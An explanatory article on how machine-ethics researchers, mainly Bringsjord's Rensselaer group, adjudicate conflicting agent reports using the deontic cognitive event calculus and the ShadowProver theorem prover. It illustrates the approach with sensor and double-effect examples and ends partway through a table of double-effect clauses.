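# Formal argument adjudication for ethical conflicts among autonomous agents

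## What problem does an ethical adjudicator solve?

Formal argument adjudication is a technique in machine ethics, the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines behave ethically. It is used when a program must decide whether an action is ethically permissible but receives conflicting reports from other programs or robots. This program, called the adjudicator, applies stated rules of reasoning to explicit statements, so a person can later read why it decided as it did. Much of the work comes from the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning Lab, Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

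### A fire, a room and three sensors

Suppose a fire breaks out in a server room that has a carbon dioxide extinguishing system. The gas will put out the fire but suffocate anyone inside. A thermal camera reports that someone is in the room. A door counter, which subtracts exits from entries, reports that the room is empty. A microphone picks up so much fan noise that it supports neither report. A fourth machine controls the gas and must determine whether releasing it is permissible.

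All four are agents, which in this field are programs or robots that take in information and act or report on it. They need not have minds. When researchers write that the camera "believes" the room is occupied, they mean roughly that its program has stored that statement or can derive it. The microphone "withholds", meaning it believes neither that the room is occupied nor that it is unoccupied.

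*Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes this predicament in general terms. An adjudicator receives statements over time from several agents, which may have received them from other agents. One reports that a statement is true, another that it is false, and a third that neither should be believed and that something else is likely to some degree. The paper calls inconsistency in such a setting "a virtual guarantee" and assumes that the adjudicator will sometimes have to decide before anyone can resolve it, as in the server room, where the fire keeps burning while the adjudicator waits.

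### What the agents can disagree about

So far the agents disagree only over a fact. Better evidence could end the dispute: somebody might look through the window.

Now suppose somebody has looked through the window, and all the agents accept that a technician is inside, wearing breathing apparatus. They also accept the rule that releasing the gas is permissible only if it puts nobody at serious risk. One agent concludes that the release is permissible because the technician has air. Another considers anyone whose life depends on a single piece of equipment to be at serious risk, so it concludes that the release is impermissible. Looking again would not resolve this conflict, because the agents disagree about what a shared principle implies. The 2021 paper allows for such conflicts by splitting a principle into clauses and letting each agent affirm or deny different ones.

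Agents can agree on every fact and on the meaning of every word and still disagree about which principles or duties count. Suppose the fire threatens a hospital ward next door. One agent follows a flat prohibition on killing, while another follows a duty to minimize the total number of deaths, so they can give opposite answers. *The Jiminy Advisor*, which proposes a machine that consults a "moral council" of stakeholders, starts from this problem. The stakeholders may follow different ethical theories, or none, so a bare yes or no from each does not give the machine enough information to decide.

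*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006), an early example from the Rensselaer group, shows how far proof can help here. It describes two robots on the night shift in an intensive care unit. One could end a patient's life support without authorization, to obtain organs for five other people. The other could delay a second patient's expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. The article sets out four ethical codes that place different requirements on the robots, and it ranks the four possible outcomes, with proper care for both patients as the best. If the robots meet their obligations, the best outcome can be proved from only one code, the one that requires good care from both robots.

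That result depends on a ranking of outcomes that people supplied, and the ranking already counts against the harsh codes. A proof can connect a code to an outcome, but an agent that cared more about the five people waiting for organs could accept the proof and still rank the outcomes differently. Evidence about a sensor's reliability would not change that agent's ranking either, though it might well settle a disagreement about who is in the server room.

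### Why the reports cannot simply go into one pile

The obvious plan is to put every report into one database, add the rule about the gas, and use a theorem prover to check whether the release is permissible. A theorem prover is a program that searches for formal proofs. In a formal proof, each statement is either given at the start or follows from earlier ones by a stated deductive rule. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Such a rule, which logicians call an inference schema, depends only on the form of the statements, so a machine can check each use of it.

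In classical logic, the standard logic of textbooks, the plan fails at once. Write O for "the room is occupied" and P for "releasing the gas is permissible". The database contains O from the camera and not-O from the door counter. The prover can then reason as follows:

1. O (the camera's report).
2. O or P (from line 1, because an "or" statement holds whenever one of its sides does).
3. P (from line 2 and the door counter's report of not-O: with one side ruled out, the other must hold).

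So the release is permissible. But replacing P with not-P in the same three lines proves that it is impermissible, and any other statement can be proved the same way. Logicians call this explosion, or *ex contradictione quodlibet*, "from a contradiction, everything follows". The derivation is usually named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces it to William of Soissons in the twelfth century.

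Cleaning the database first is only a partial cure. No general algorithm can detect every contradiction, according to the same entry, and one that stays hidden can still generate spurious answers. Another response is to use a paraconsistent logic, one in which contradictions do not explode. The first formal one to be worked out in detail, by the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski in 1948, was designed for almost exactly the adjudicator's situation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* describes his starting point as a discussion among people who may each be consistent but disagree with one another, so the group as a whole holds inconsistent information. Jaśkowski's logic does not allow statements from different speakers to be joined. But Lewis's derivation has only two steps, so a logic that avoids it has to give one up, usually the reasoning by elimination in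 line 3, which people rely on all the time.

A different remedy keeps classical logic but applies it only to consistent parts of the database. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains the method, which goes back to Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor in 1970. The method finds the largest sets of reports that contain no contradiction and accepts only what follows from every one of them. In the server room there are two such sets: "there is a fire" with "the room is occupied", and "there is a fire" with "the room is not occupied". The machine can therefore conclude that there is a fire, but not whether the room is occupied, which determines whether the gas is lethal.

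Both remedies prevent the absurdity, but neither determines which report to believe. To decide that, the adjudicator has to keep track of who reported what. "The room is occupied" contradicts "the room is not occupied", but "the camera believes that the room is occupied" does not contradict "the door counter believes that the room is not occupied", and in this case both are true. "The camera believes that" is a modal operator, an expression that turns a statement into a new one whose truth does not depend only on whether the original is true. With such operators, the adjudicator can record every report without contradiction and reason about the reports before accepting any of them.

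The statements inside the operators also need quantifiers, the logical words "all" and "some". The camera's report is "some person is in the room", and the rule about the gas covers all persons. Combining quantifiers with modal operators distinguishes a camera's belief that someone or other is in the room from its belief that a particular person is there. Only the second belief would help a rescue team know whom to look for.

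Deontic logic adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. In the standard version, the basic operator means "it ought to be that" and does not specify who ought to act, though later systems do. The standard version also has an axiom that if something ought to be the case, it is false that its opposite ought to be. Two agents who report opposite obligations therefore contradict each other just as the camera and the door counter do, and pooling their duties leads to the same explosion.

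### Votes, aggregates and reasons

The machine can't reliably settle conflicting sensor reports by counting votes, because several sensors can make the same error. If a thermal camera reports that a room is occupied, a second sensor reports that it is empty, and a third abstains, the vote is tied. Two more thermal cameras of the same model would make it three to one for "occupied". But if a hot equipment cabinet looks like a person on one of those cameras, it looks like a person on all of them, so the extra votes add no evidence that someone is in the room.

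Aggregation combines several agents' conclusions into one, and voting is its simplest form. More refined procedures can give some sources more weight, or look for the overall position that departs least from the individual ones. Gabriella Pigozzi notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* that the formal study of merging beliefs deals with independent and equally reliable sources, but three cameras with a common flaw are not independent.

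Aggregation has a further trouble that matters for ethical principles in particular. Pigozzi illustrates it with a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if, and only if, the contract forbade an act and the defendant did it. Three judges vote:

| | Did the contract forbid the act? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
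|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge on a court can be consistent while the majority accepts both conditions for liability and still rejects liability. The defendant then loses if the court votes on the conditions and wins if it votes on the verdict. The same inconsistency can arise when a group of agents votes on an ethical principle made of several clauses. The group could accept every clause that makes an action permissible and still vote that the action is impermissible.

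An adjudicator requires the reasons behind conclusions, which neither a vote nor an aggregate of conclusions contains. An argument here is a chain of statements in which each step follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. A proof is an argument whose rules are all deductive, so true premises guarantee the conclusion. Sensor readings seldom support a proof. For example, the door counter's argument might be that the counter stands at zero, that the room is normally empty when it does, and that the room is therefore empty. The word "normally" makes this reasoning defeasible, meaning that its conclusion may be withdrawn when new information arrives. In the textbook example, Tweety is a bird and therefore presumably flies, but that conclusion is withdrawn when one learns that Tweety is a penguin. In deductive reasoning, by contrast, adding a premise to a proof cannot undo its conclusion.

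Suppose the building plans show a loading hatch at the back of the server room. The door counter still reads zero, but this no longer supports the conclusion that the room is empty, because people can enter through the hatch. The hatch doesn't weaken the inference that the warm, human-sized shape on the camera is a person. The adjudicator now has grounds to believe, with some caution, that the room is occupied, and under the rule about serious risk it should keep the gas off. It would have the same grounds even if ten door counters had all reported an empty room.

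Bringsjord and colleagues insist on this difference in the 2021 paper, and they distinguish adjudication even from "argument aggregation", which combines arguments but ignores the steps inside them. The distinction is less clear in practice than in their definitions, because the adjudicator they build ranks beliefs partly by how many agents hold them. Adjudication is also more demanding because it needs arguments, and a device that sends only the word "occupied" has not supplied one. Somebody must write the rules for inferring a person from a warm shape, and those rules may be wrong.

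Sometimes the available reasons don't settle the question. Under the rule in the 2006 article, robots should then perform only actions that can be proved permissible, so without a proof the gas stays off. But the article also calls for robots to perform their obligatory actions, except where actions tie or conflict, and releasing the gas may be obligatory if the fire is spreading toward the ward. Requiring proof before acting protects the person who might be in the server room but leaves the patients next door at greater risk.

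### Two lines of work

The study of defeasible reasoning in artificial intelligence is older than machine ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* lists several systems from the early 1980s, including Raymond Reiter's default logic, in which special rules permit a conclusion if it is consistent with what one knows. The philosopher John Pollock then built OSCAR, a program that constructed arguments from premises of different strengths and let stronger arguments defeat weaker ones. A large literature on formal argumentation developed at the same time, much of it based on graphs that record which arguments attack which, but not their content.

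Machine ethics took shape in the mid-2000s, with a workshop in 2004, a symposium in 2005 and a journal issue in 2006 for which the Rensselaer group wrote the article about the hospital robots. That article barely discusses disagreement between agents. In its approach, people choose the ethical code in advance, and a robot that cannot reach a verdict stops and consults them. Other researchers took up disagreement before the group's 2021 paper. The idea of a moral council that uses formal argument to bring stakeholders into agreement dates from 2018, and the 2021 paper cites an earlier call by Jean-Gabriel Ganascia for handling conflicting ethical positions as they arise. The 2021 paper focuses on conflicting reports. In its worked example, drones and a radar report on whether civilians are inside a building that a military squad may destroy.

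Argumentation researchers had been handling conflict for decades by 2021, so the 2021 paper needs a reason not to borrow their tools. The main reason it gives is that graph-based methods discard the inner steps that a person would want to inspect. This is a fair criticism of the graphs but a less convincing one of ASPIC+, an argumentation system that does represent those steps. Bringsjord and his co-authors object that some ASPIC+ rules only create a presumption in favour of their conclusions, whereas they want every inference to be mechanically checkable. But a machine can check whether a presumptive rule was applied correctly, just as it can for modus ponens, and they themselves hold that non-deductive rules can be checked in this way. In 2024 the group returned to the subject in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, which covers agents whose perception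 has gone wrong.

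## How can a machine prove things about what agents believe and ought to do?

Recording each report as some agent's belief keeps the adjudicator's database consistent. To draw conclusions from those beliefs, the adjudicator also needs rules for reasoning with words like "believes", "says" and "ought", and a program that searches for proofs using them. The Rensselaer group built both. The rules belong to logics it calls cognitive calculi, the main one being the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), and the program is a theorem prover called ShadowProver.

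### Why "knows" cannot be an ordinary predicate

First-order logic has "all", "some" and predicates such as "is a person" or "owns". Programmers have spent decades making theorem provers for it fast, so it would be convenient to treat "knows" as one more predicate. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, show what happens then. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the detective hasn't found that out and doesn't know that Moe is the killer. Nothing in this story is contradictory, yet a contradiction follows in two steps:

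1. Knows(detective, Killer(owner(knife))) (given).
2. Not Knows(detective, Killer(Moe)) (given).
3. Moe = owner(knife) (given).
4. Knows(detective, Killer(Moe)) (from lines 1 and 3, putting one name for Moe in place of another).
5. Contradiction (from lines 2 and 4).

Line 4 relies on the rule in first-order logic that if two expressions name the same thing, one can replace the other in any statement. We would want to keep this rule for statements like "Moe is left-handed", but it can fail in "the detective knows that Moe is the killer", whose truth depends on how the detective thinks of Moe as well as on who Moe is. Logicians therefore call "knows" and "believes" intensional (not "intentional"). An adjudicator would face this problem constantly. For example, the camera's "warm shape beside rack six" may be the door log's "holder of badge 4417", though neither device has recorded that they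 are the same person.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried a series of cleverer first-order encodings in a 2012 paper and still ended up with inconsistencies. Their alternative is a modal operator with its own rules for drawing inferences inside the sentence it governs. Under those rules, the detective can get from line 1 to line 4 only after learning that Moe owns the knife.

### The vocabulary of DCEC

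DCEC has eight operators, which Bringsjord and colleagues present most clearly in their 2024 paper. In the table, φ stands for any sentence, including one that already contains operators.

| Operator | Reading |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | Agent a perceives at time t that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | a knows at t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | a desires at t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
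| S(a, b, t, φ) | a says to b at t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | It is common knowledge at t that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | If φ holds, a ought at t to see to χ, where χ is the doing or not doing of some action |

The operators include times because ethical judgments often depend on what an agent believed or intended when it acted. A machine that learns at 12:05 that the room was occupied did not know it at noon. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) lists time-indexed operators as one of four things a logic needs to express principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harmful acts if the agent's intentions meet certain conditions. The logic also needs several operators that can work together, quantifiers for comparing actions, and a way to express an agent's beliefs about itself as itself. A robot might believe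 that the robot in bay three is blocking the exit without realizing that it is the robot in bay three.

Unlike the operator of standard deontic logic, the obligation operator O takes an agent, a time, a condition and an action. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that the standard operator is known to lead to contradictions, and that adding the condition prevents the ones usually listed.

The operators are built on the event calculus, a first-order theory of change that AI researchers use to work out the effects of actions. It describes events, which happen at moments, and fluents, which are conditions that can hold at some moments and not others. Releasing the carbon dioxide is an event that initiates the fluent "the room is full of gas", and running the extractor fans is an event that terminates it. Once initiated, a fluent continues to hold unless something interrupts it. The adjudicator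 can therefore conclude that the gas will still be there in ten minutes, although nobody has entered a statement about that moment. If someone adds that the fans start in five minutes, the adjudicator has to withdraw that conclusion. So even DCEC, which the group describes as its deductive calculus, contains some defeasible reasoning, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge in passing.

For their 2021 paper on adjudication Bringsjord and colleagues used a much smaller relative, the micro cognitive calculus or μC, whose only operators are belief and common knowledge. They illustrate it with the sentence "John believes now that Mary believed that it was raining", which becomes:

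∃t < now: B(john, now, B(mary, t, holds(raining, t)))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Rain is a fluent that holds at t, Mary believes at t that it does, and John believes now that she believed it. The opening "∃t < now" means "there is a moment t earlier than now such that". Because it stands outside John's belief, the formula is about one particular moment, perhaps Tuesday at noon, when John thinks Mary believed it was raining. Placing it inside John's belief would give the weaker statement that John thinks Mary believed it at some earlier time. The English sentence could mean either, and Bringsjord and colleagues offer their formula only as one possible formalization.

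### Rules for belief, speech and perception

The calculi keep the usual first-order rules and add inference schemata for the operators. The schema for belief does most of the work. In μC it runs as follows:

*From B(a, t1, φ1), …, B(a, tm, φm), and a proof of ψ from φ1, …, φm, infer B(a, t, ψ), for any t later than t1, …, tm.*

If the camera believes that there is a warm shape in the room and that every warm shape of that size is a person, it will believe a moment later that there is a person in the room. The schema also carries beliefs forward in time because any sentence follows from itself, so an agent that believes something at noon still believes it at one o'clock.

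DCEC's schema for speech is the one that gets reports into the adjudicator:

*From S(s, h, t, φ), infer B(h, t, B(s, t, φ)).*

When the camera tells the adjudicator that the room is occupied, the adjudicator comes to believe that the camera believes it. It does not yet believe that the room is occupied. The schema does, however, take every speaker to be sincere. A hearer always concludes that the speaker believes what it said, so a lying agent would need separate treatment. (In the group's graded calculus, where beliefs have different strengths, hearing a statement also gives the hearer a weak belief in the statement itself.)

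In DCEC, if an agent perceives φ, a prover can infer that the agent knows φ, and from that it can infer φ itself. Suppose a programmer enters "the camera perceives that the room is occupied" and "the door counter perceives that the room is not occupied". The prover can then derive both claims about the room as plain facts, which causes the explosion that the operators were meant to prevent. "Perceives" in DCEC means "perceives correctly", so a programmer should enter a reading that could be wrong as a belief or as something said. The graded calculus adds a schema for inferring a strong but not certain belief from perception, but the version printed in 2024 also keeps the older schemata.

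The treatment of intention has a similar quirk. One schema in the 2024 version implies that if an agent intends an action, the agent perceives that the action happens. By the same route as before, it then follows that the action does happen. This may suit a robot that never fails to carry out its own commands, but it does not suit people.

The schemata work together in a dinner party example from *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019), in which a guest, Robert, is in the grand house of hosts he has never met. A talk, *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2019), formalizes the example with two premises, that it is common knowledge that anyone who displays wealth is wealthy, and that it is common knowledge that Robert perceives his host displaying wealth. When something is common knowledge, everyone knows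 it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. From these premises, the group's software proved in about 0.9 seconds that Robert believes his host is wealthy, that the host believes Robert believes this, and that Robert believes the host believes it.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu note in the story that the hosts may not really be wealthy, but their premises rule this out. Under these premises, if Robert perceives the display, it happened, and anyone who displays wealth is wealthy. The formal version therefore excludes a host who is bluffing with borrowed silver, and an adjudicator will often need to consider possibilities like this.

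### Meaning without possible worlds

Schemata determine what one may infer from "the camera believes that the room is occupied". Most logicians would also ask what makes such a statement true. Since about 1960, the usual answer has involved possible worlds, or ways things might be. The camera believes that the room is occupied if the room is occupied in every world compatible with its beliefs. The person inside is tall in some of those worlds and short in others, but the room is occupied in all of them.

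The Rensselaer group rejects this approach. RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi*, a page on the group's website, describes three steps for turning an ordinary logic into a calculus: adding operators for mental verbs, removing the part of the logic that assigns truth conditions, and adding inference schemata for the new operators. An operator's meaning is then just its role in proofs, an idea known as proof-theoretic semantics. For example, someone who knows that "A and B" follows from A together with B, and that each of them follows from "A and B", arguably knows everything there is to know about "and". Bringsjord and colleagues hold that the belief schema quoted above likewise gives the full meaning of "believes" in μC.

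In their talk, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave two reasons for preferring this. Possible worlds are "not cognitively realistic", and knowledge requires an argument or justification, which is hard to represent with worlds. The second reason seems more important here, since an adjudicator has to examine agents' justifications. A footnote in the 2024 paper traces Bringsjord's rejection of possible worlds to his 1985 proof that such structures are mathematically impossible. That proof can only count against a richer idea of what a world is, because a possible-worlds model in mathematics is just a set of points with some relations between them, and logicians construct such models every day.

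A logic that defines its connectives by rules alone, without models, can end up with rules that prove anything. The logician Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with an invented connective, "tonk". Its rules are that "A tonk B" follows from A, and that B follows from "A tonk B". Anyone who accepts both can prove any B from any A. Such a logic therefore needs some way to tell good rules from rules like these. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that DCEC may take in any new construct as long as it has "appropriate inference schemata", but they give no test of what is appropriate. A model would provide one. If all the premises are true in some model, and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, then no contradiction can follow from those premises.

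A logical system is sound if everything it proves is true in all models where the premises are true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true in all those models. Bringsjord and colleagues argued in 2021 that it is "nonsensical" to ask whether a cognitive calculus is sound or complete, because it has no models. They mention that the calculi have another kind of formal semantics, based on hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points), but leave it out of scope.

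The 2019 talk comes closest to filling the gap. It covers a tiny fragment with belief as its only operator and no times or quantifiers. A "structure" consists of a set of ordinary sentences and, for each agent, a further structure. An ordinary sentence holds in a structure if one can prove it from the structure's set. "The camera believes φ" holds if φ holds in the camera's structure. To check whether the camera believes that the door counter believes the room is empty, one goes into the camera's structure, then into the door counter's structure inside that one, and looks for a proof of "the room is empty". Provability thus replaces truth in a world. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord then argue, case by case, that resolution preserves what holds in a structure. (Resolution, the rule behind many first-order provers, infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C".) This is a respectable start, but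 the fragment can't express the sentence about John and Mary, let alone an obligation.

### Agents who believe every consequence of their beliefs

Possible-worlds models of belief are commonly criticized for making every agent logically omniscient. A theorem of logic is true in every world, so every agent believes it, however long the proof. DCEC has the same problem. Under its belief schema, an agent believes everything provable from its beliefs, so an agent that believes the axioms of arithmetic believes every theorem that follows from them. If omniscience makes possible worlds cognitively unrealistic, the belief schema is unrealistic for the same reason.

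Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that "normal humans" are not like this. They defend the schema as a model of idealized agents and suggest that it fits organizations and strategic actors better than ordinary people. They also mention that some dialects limit how deeply operators can be nested. Even with that limit, an agent still believes all the consequences at each level.

In DCEC, an agent believes everything that its beliefs imply. This hardly matters for a thermal camera, because "the camera believes φ" is just shorthand for "the camera's stored data imply φ". It matters a good deal for a nurse who has read two drug manuals and believes every line of both. Suppose the manuals together imply that a certain combination of drugs is lethal, but nobody has ever connected the two passages. DCEC still counts the nurse as believing that the combination is lethal. If the nurse gave it by mistake,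 a principle that judges acts by what the agent believed would treat the nurse as having knowingly given a lethal combination.

The problem gets worse when an agent changes its mind. Suppose the camera believes at noon that the room is occupied, and at one o'clock, after the person has left, that it is empty. If the stored sentences don't include times, the schema carries the noon belief forward, so the camera now believes both and therefore believes everything, including that the gas is harmless. The operator keeps this explosion out of the adjudicator's own beliefs, but not out of the camera's. One remedy is to put the time into the sentence, as in "the room is occupied at noon". This works when the world changes, but not when an agent was wrong about noon and later corrects itself. The graded calculus has better protection, because its main belief schema applies only to premises that are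 consistent with one another.

### How ShadowProver works

Govindarajulu and colleagues wanted to use existing first-order provers rather than write a new one. There are two obvious ways to do this. One is to translate operators into predicates, which is fast but leads to the contradiction about Moe. The other is to describe the rules of the calculus in first-order logic and have the prover reason about what those rules can prove. This is accurate, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call it "excruciatingly slow".

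ShadowProver instead hides the modal parts of a problem from the first-order prover. To "shadow" a formula is to replace each part that begins with a modal operator by an atom, a sentence letter with no internal structure. The same part always gets the same letter. The program then runs a loop:

1. Shadow the premises and the goal.
2. Give the shadows to a first-order prover. If it finds a proof, stop and return it.
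3. Otherwise, go back to the original premises, apply the modal schemata, and add whatever they yield. This includes reasoning forward inside each agent's beliefs.
4. If nothing new has turned up, report failure. If something has, return to step 1 with the larger set of premises.

In the knife case, line 1 becomes A1 and line 2 becomes not-A2, while "Moe = owner(knife)" stays as it is. Because A1 doesn't contain the phrase "owner(knife)", the prover can't replace that phrase with "Moe", and the problem no longer arises.

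A small example from the server room shows the whole loop. At time t1, the camera believes that something warm is in the room and that any place with something warm in it is occupied. A safety rule requires the machine to hold the gas if the camera believes at a later time, t2, that the room is occupied. The goal is to prove Hold(gas).

| Premise | Its shadow |
|---|---|
| B(camera, t1, Warm(room)) | A1 |
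| B(camera, t1, for all x, if Warm(x) then Occupied(x)) | A2 |
| If B(camera, t2, Occupied(room)), then Hold(gas) | If A3, then Hold(gas) |

In the first round the first-order prover receives A1, A2 and "if A3, then Hold(gas)". Nothing gives it A3, so it fails.

The program then applies the belief schema. It takes the contents of the camera's two beliefs out of their operators, which leaves the ordinary first-order problem of proving Occupied(room) from Warm(room) and the rule that warm places are occupied. The proof takes two lines. The program then puts the conclusion back inside the operator and adds B(camera, t2, Occupied(room)) to the premises.

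In the second round this new premise becomes A3, because A3 already stands for the same formula in the safety rule. The prover infers Hold(gas) from A3 and "if A3, then Hold(gas)", and the loop stops. If the camera had sent its two beliefs as messages, the speech schema would have put them one layer deeper, inside the adjudicator's beliefs, and the program would have had to unwrap two operators instead of one.

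Quantifiers that reach into beliefs are harder to handle, and the published sketch of the algorithm can find a contradiction where there is none. Consider three statements: every camera believes that the alarm is on, unit 7 is a camera, and something does not believe that the alarm is on. They are consistent, since the thing that lacks the belief could be a door counter. In symbols, the first and third statements both contain the formula B(x, t, Alarm), under "for all x" in the first and "there is an x" in the third. The algorithm gives identical formulas the same letter, so both become A1. The shadows are then "if anything is a camera, A1", "unit 7 is a camera" and "not A1", which contradict one another. Writing y instead of x in the third statement would remove the contradiction. The program may well rename variables or treat such cases separately, but the sketch includes neither step.

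ShadowProver uses SNARK, a first-order prover from the research institute SRI. Govindarajulu and colleagues chose it partly because it has built-in reasoning about arithmetic and lists. The group has also had another DCEC prover, TALOS, which RAIR Lab's *Computational Reasoners* describes as based on a different first-order system, SPASS. ShadowProver is open source, but the installation notes in RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* require Java 8 and warn that newer versions have failed.

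### What the prover can guarantee

A user would like to know that ShadowProver accepts only proofs that the schemata allow, and that it finds a proof whenever one exists. These properties are also called soundness and completeness, but here they compare a program with a set of rules and involve no models, so the argument that the question is nonsensical does not apply. In 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues left proving both properties to future work. Neither of the later papers proves them, and the 2024 paper puts them beyond its scope. The problem with variables is the kind that a soundness proof would have exposed.

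Bringsjord and Govindarajulu offer a theorem as "theoretical justification" for the method: any inference made with mechanically checkable schemata has a corresponding inference in first-order logic. This is true because first-order logic can describe the workings of any computer program, including one that checks proofs. But the theorem justifies the slow method, which encodes the rules themselves. It doesn't show whether a loop that hides the modal parts and adds a few consequences at a time will reach the same conclusions.

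Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every set of first-order premises and every conclusion, whether the conclusion follows. DCEC and μC contain first-order logic, so this limit applies even to a perfect prover for them. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may never end if none does.

Bringsjord and colleagues argue in 2024 that even the one-sided guarantee fails for some of their calculi, because these include second-order logic, which allows "all" and "some" to range over properties as well as things. But the result they cite is about truth in all models, which they have given up. If a program can check each step of a proof, as they require, another program can find a proof, if one exists, by going through all possible proofs in order of length. The guarantee does fail for schemata that require the *absence* of a proof. The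 graded calculus has some of these, including one that carries a belief forward in time only if there is no proof that the agent no longer holds it.

To avoid searching forever, ShadowProver gives up after a preset time. In the three case studies of the 2024 paper, no run took more than three seconds on a laptop, and none came near its time limit. In the 2021 drone scenario, reasoning about each of the four reports took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds. These are small problems with premises that the researchers wrote for the purpose, so the times are a poor guide to how the prover would perform with a thousand premises.

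A proof found before the time limit is valid, but a timeout shows only that the search failed. Under the group's 2006 rule, the machine must prove that releasing the gas is permissible before doing so, so a timeout keeps the gas off. But if the machine may release the gas unless it can prove that someone is inside, a timeout could lead it to release the gas into an occupied room.

ShadowProver is hard to compare with other provers because nobody seems to have run them on the same problems. Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no similar system existed for DCEC and that they planned to isolate fragments for benchmarking. When asked about QMLTP, a library of test problems for quantified modal logic, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu replied that their operators take agents and times as arguments and that their goals are different. They added that the standard translation of modal logic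 into classical logic works only for propositional logics, which lack quantifiers.

Later evidence weakens the case for assuming that translation must be either inconsistent or hopelessly slow. *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics* (2022) compares provers built for modal logic with classical provers working on translations of the same quantified problems. The modal provers proved the most theorems in two thirds of the logics tested, but their lead was never more than 6.1%. Translation did better in S5, by 9.3% on average, and was much better at showing that a conjecture is false. These were standard modal logics with possible-worlds semantics, so the results don't necessarily apply to DCEC.

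Bringsjord and colleagues' boldest reply to worries about efficiency is that expressive logics can make proofs shorter. They cite Gödel's speed-up theorem against most researchers' assumption that the more a logic can express, the harder it is to automate. Some statements about numbers can be proved in both first-order and second-order logic, and no computable function limits how much shorter the second-order proofs can be. In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos gave an example of an inference that takes a few pages to prove in second-order logic, but whose first-order proof would have more symbols than any physical computer could store.

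The theorem is about the length of proofs, and a short proof can still be hard to find because a richer logic permits many more steps at each point. Bringsjord and colleagues claim only that engineers "just might find staggering gains" in particular cases. In their closest example, a dog trainer knows that some properties are scary, that long incisors and prominent muscles are among them, and that any dog with such a property is scary. He perceives that a dog called Rover has both, and ShadowProver proves that Rover is scary, using a version of DCEC that can quantify over properties. But the same conclusion follows in a few lines of first-order reasoning if one treats "having long incisors" as an object to which a dog can be related, so the example does not test the speed-up.

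## How is an ethical principle turned into conditions a machine can check?

A theorem prover can work out what follows from an ethical rule, but only after somebody has written the rule as a formula. Bringsjord and colleagues put every ethical problem into one general form:

Γ ∪ Σ ⊢ ρ(a, α, t)?

Γ is the machine's background knowledge, such as what carbon dioxide does to people. Σ describes the situation, including what each agent believes. The symbol ⊢ means "prove". The machine has to check whether Γ and Σ together prove that action α satisfies the ethical principle ρ for agent a at time t. If they don't, the action may violate the principle, or Γ and Σ may not contain enough information to tell.

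Many ethical theories fit this form. One version of utilitarianism holds that an action is obligatory if and only if it produces the most happiness of all the actions open to the agent. This principle can serve as ρ, as can a "mental" version in which the action is obligatory if and only if the agent *believes* that it produces the most happiness. The two versions can give different answers when a machine's beliefs are false. If it releases the gas while wrongly believing that the server room is empty, it may satisfy the second version and violate the first.

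### Splitting a principle into clauses

There are infinitely many ways to break a formula ρ into parts. Bringsjord and colleagues choose clauses ρ1, …, ρk that match the principle as people state it in ordinary language, and ρ holds if and only if every clause does. Each agent can then affirm some clauses, deny others, and neither affirm nor deny the rest. An agent can also both affirm and deny the same clause, which Bringsjord and colleagues use to represent a faulty sensor.

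Suppose a principle permits releasing the gas only if no standing order forbids it and the benefit clearly outweighs the harm. The camera and the door counter give conflicting reports about whether anyone is inside. This conflict affects only the second clause, so the adjudicator can treat the first as settled. In the group's own scenario, about a squad that may destroy a former hospital, all the conflicting reports also bear on one clause. But the principle fails if any clause fails, so the adjudicator has to accept every clause before it can permit the action.

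### The doctrine of double effect, clause by clause

The principle in that scenario is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's argument that one may kill an attacker in self-defence provided one does not intend to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bomber pilots whose bombs will kill the same number of civilians. The doctrine condemns the pilot who aims to kill civilians to break the enemy's will, but may permit the pilot who aims at a military target and foresees the deaths as a side effect.

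Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turned the doctrine into the following conditions in 2017. The 2021 paper uses all of them except F5 and labels them ρ1 to ρ5.

| Clause | In words | What the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The action is not forbidden | No proof that the agent ought not to do it |
| F2 | The net benefit exceeds a threshold γ | A proof that it does |
| F3a | The agent intends the good effects | A proof that it intends at least one |
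| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect | No proof that it intends one |
| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one | A proof of this |
| F5 | The agent would rather not have to act | Left for future work |

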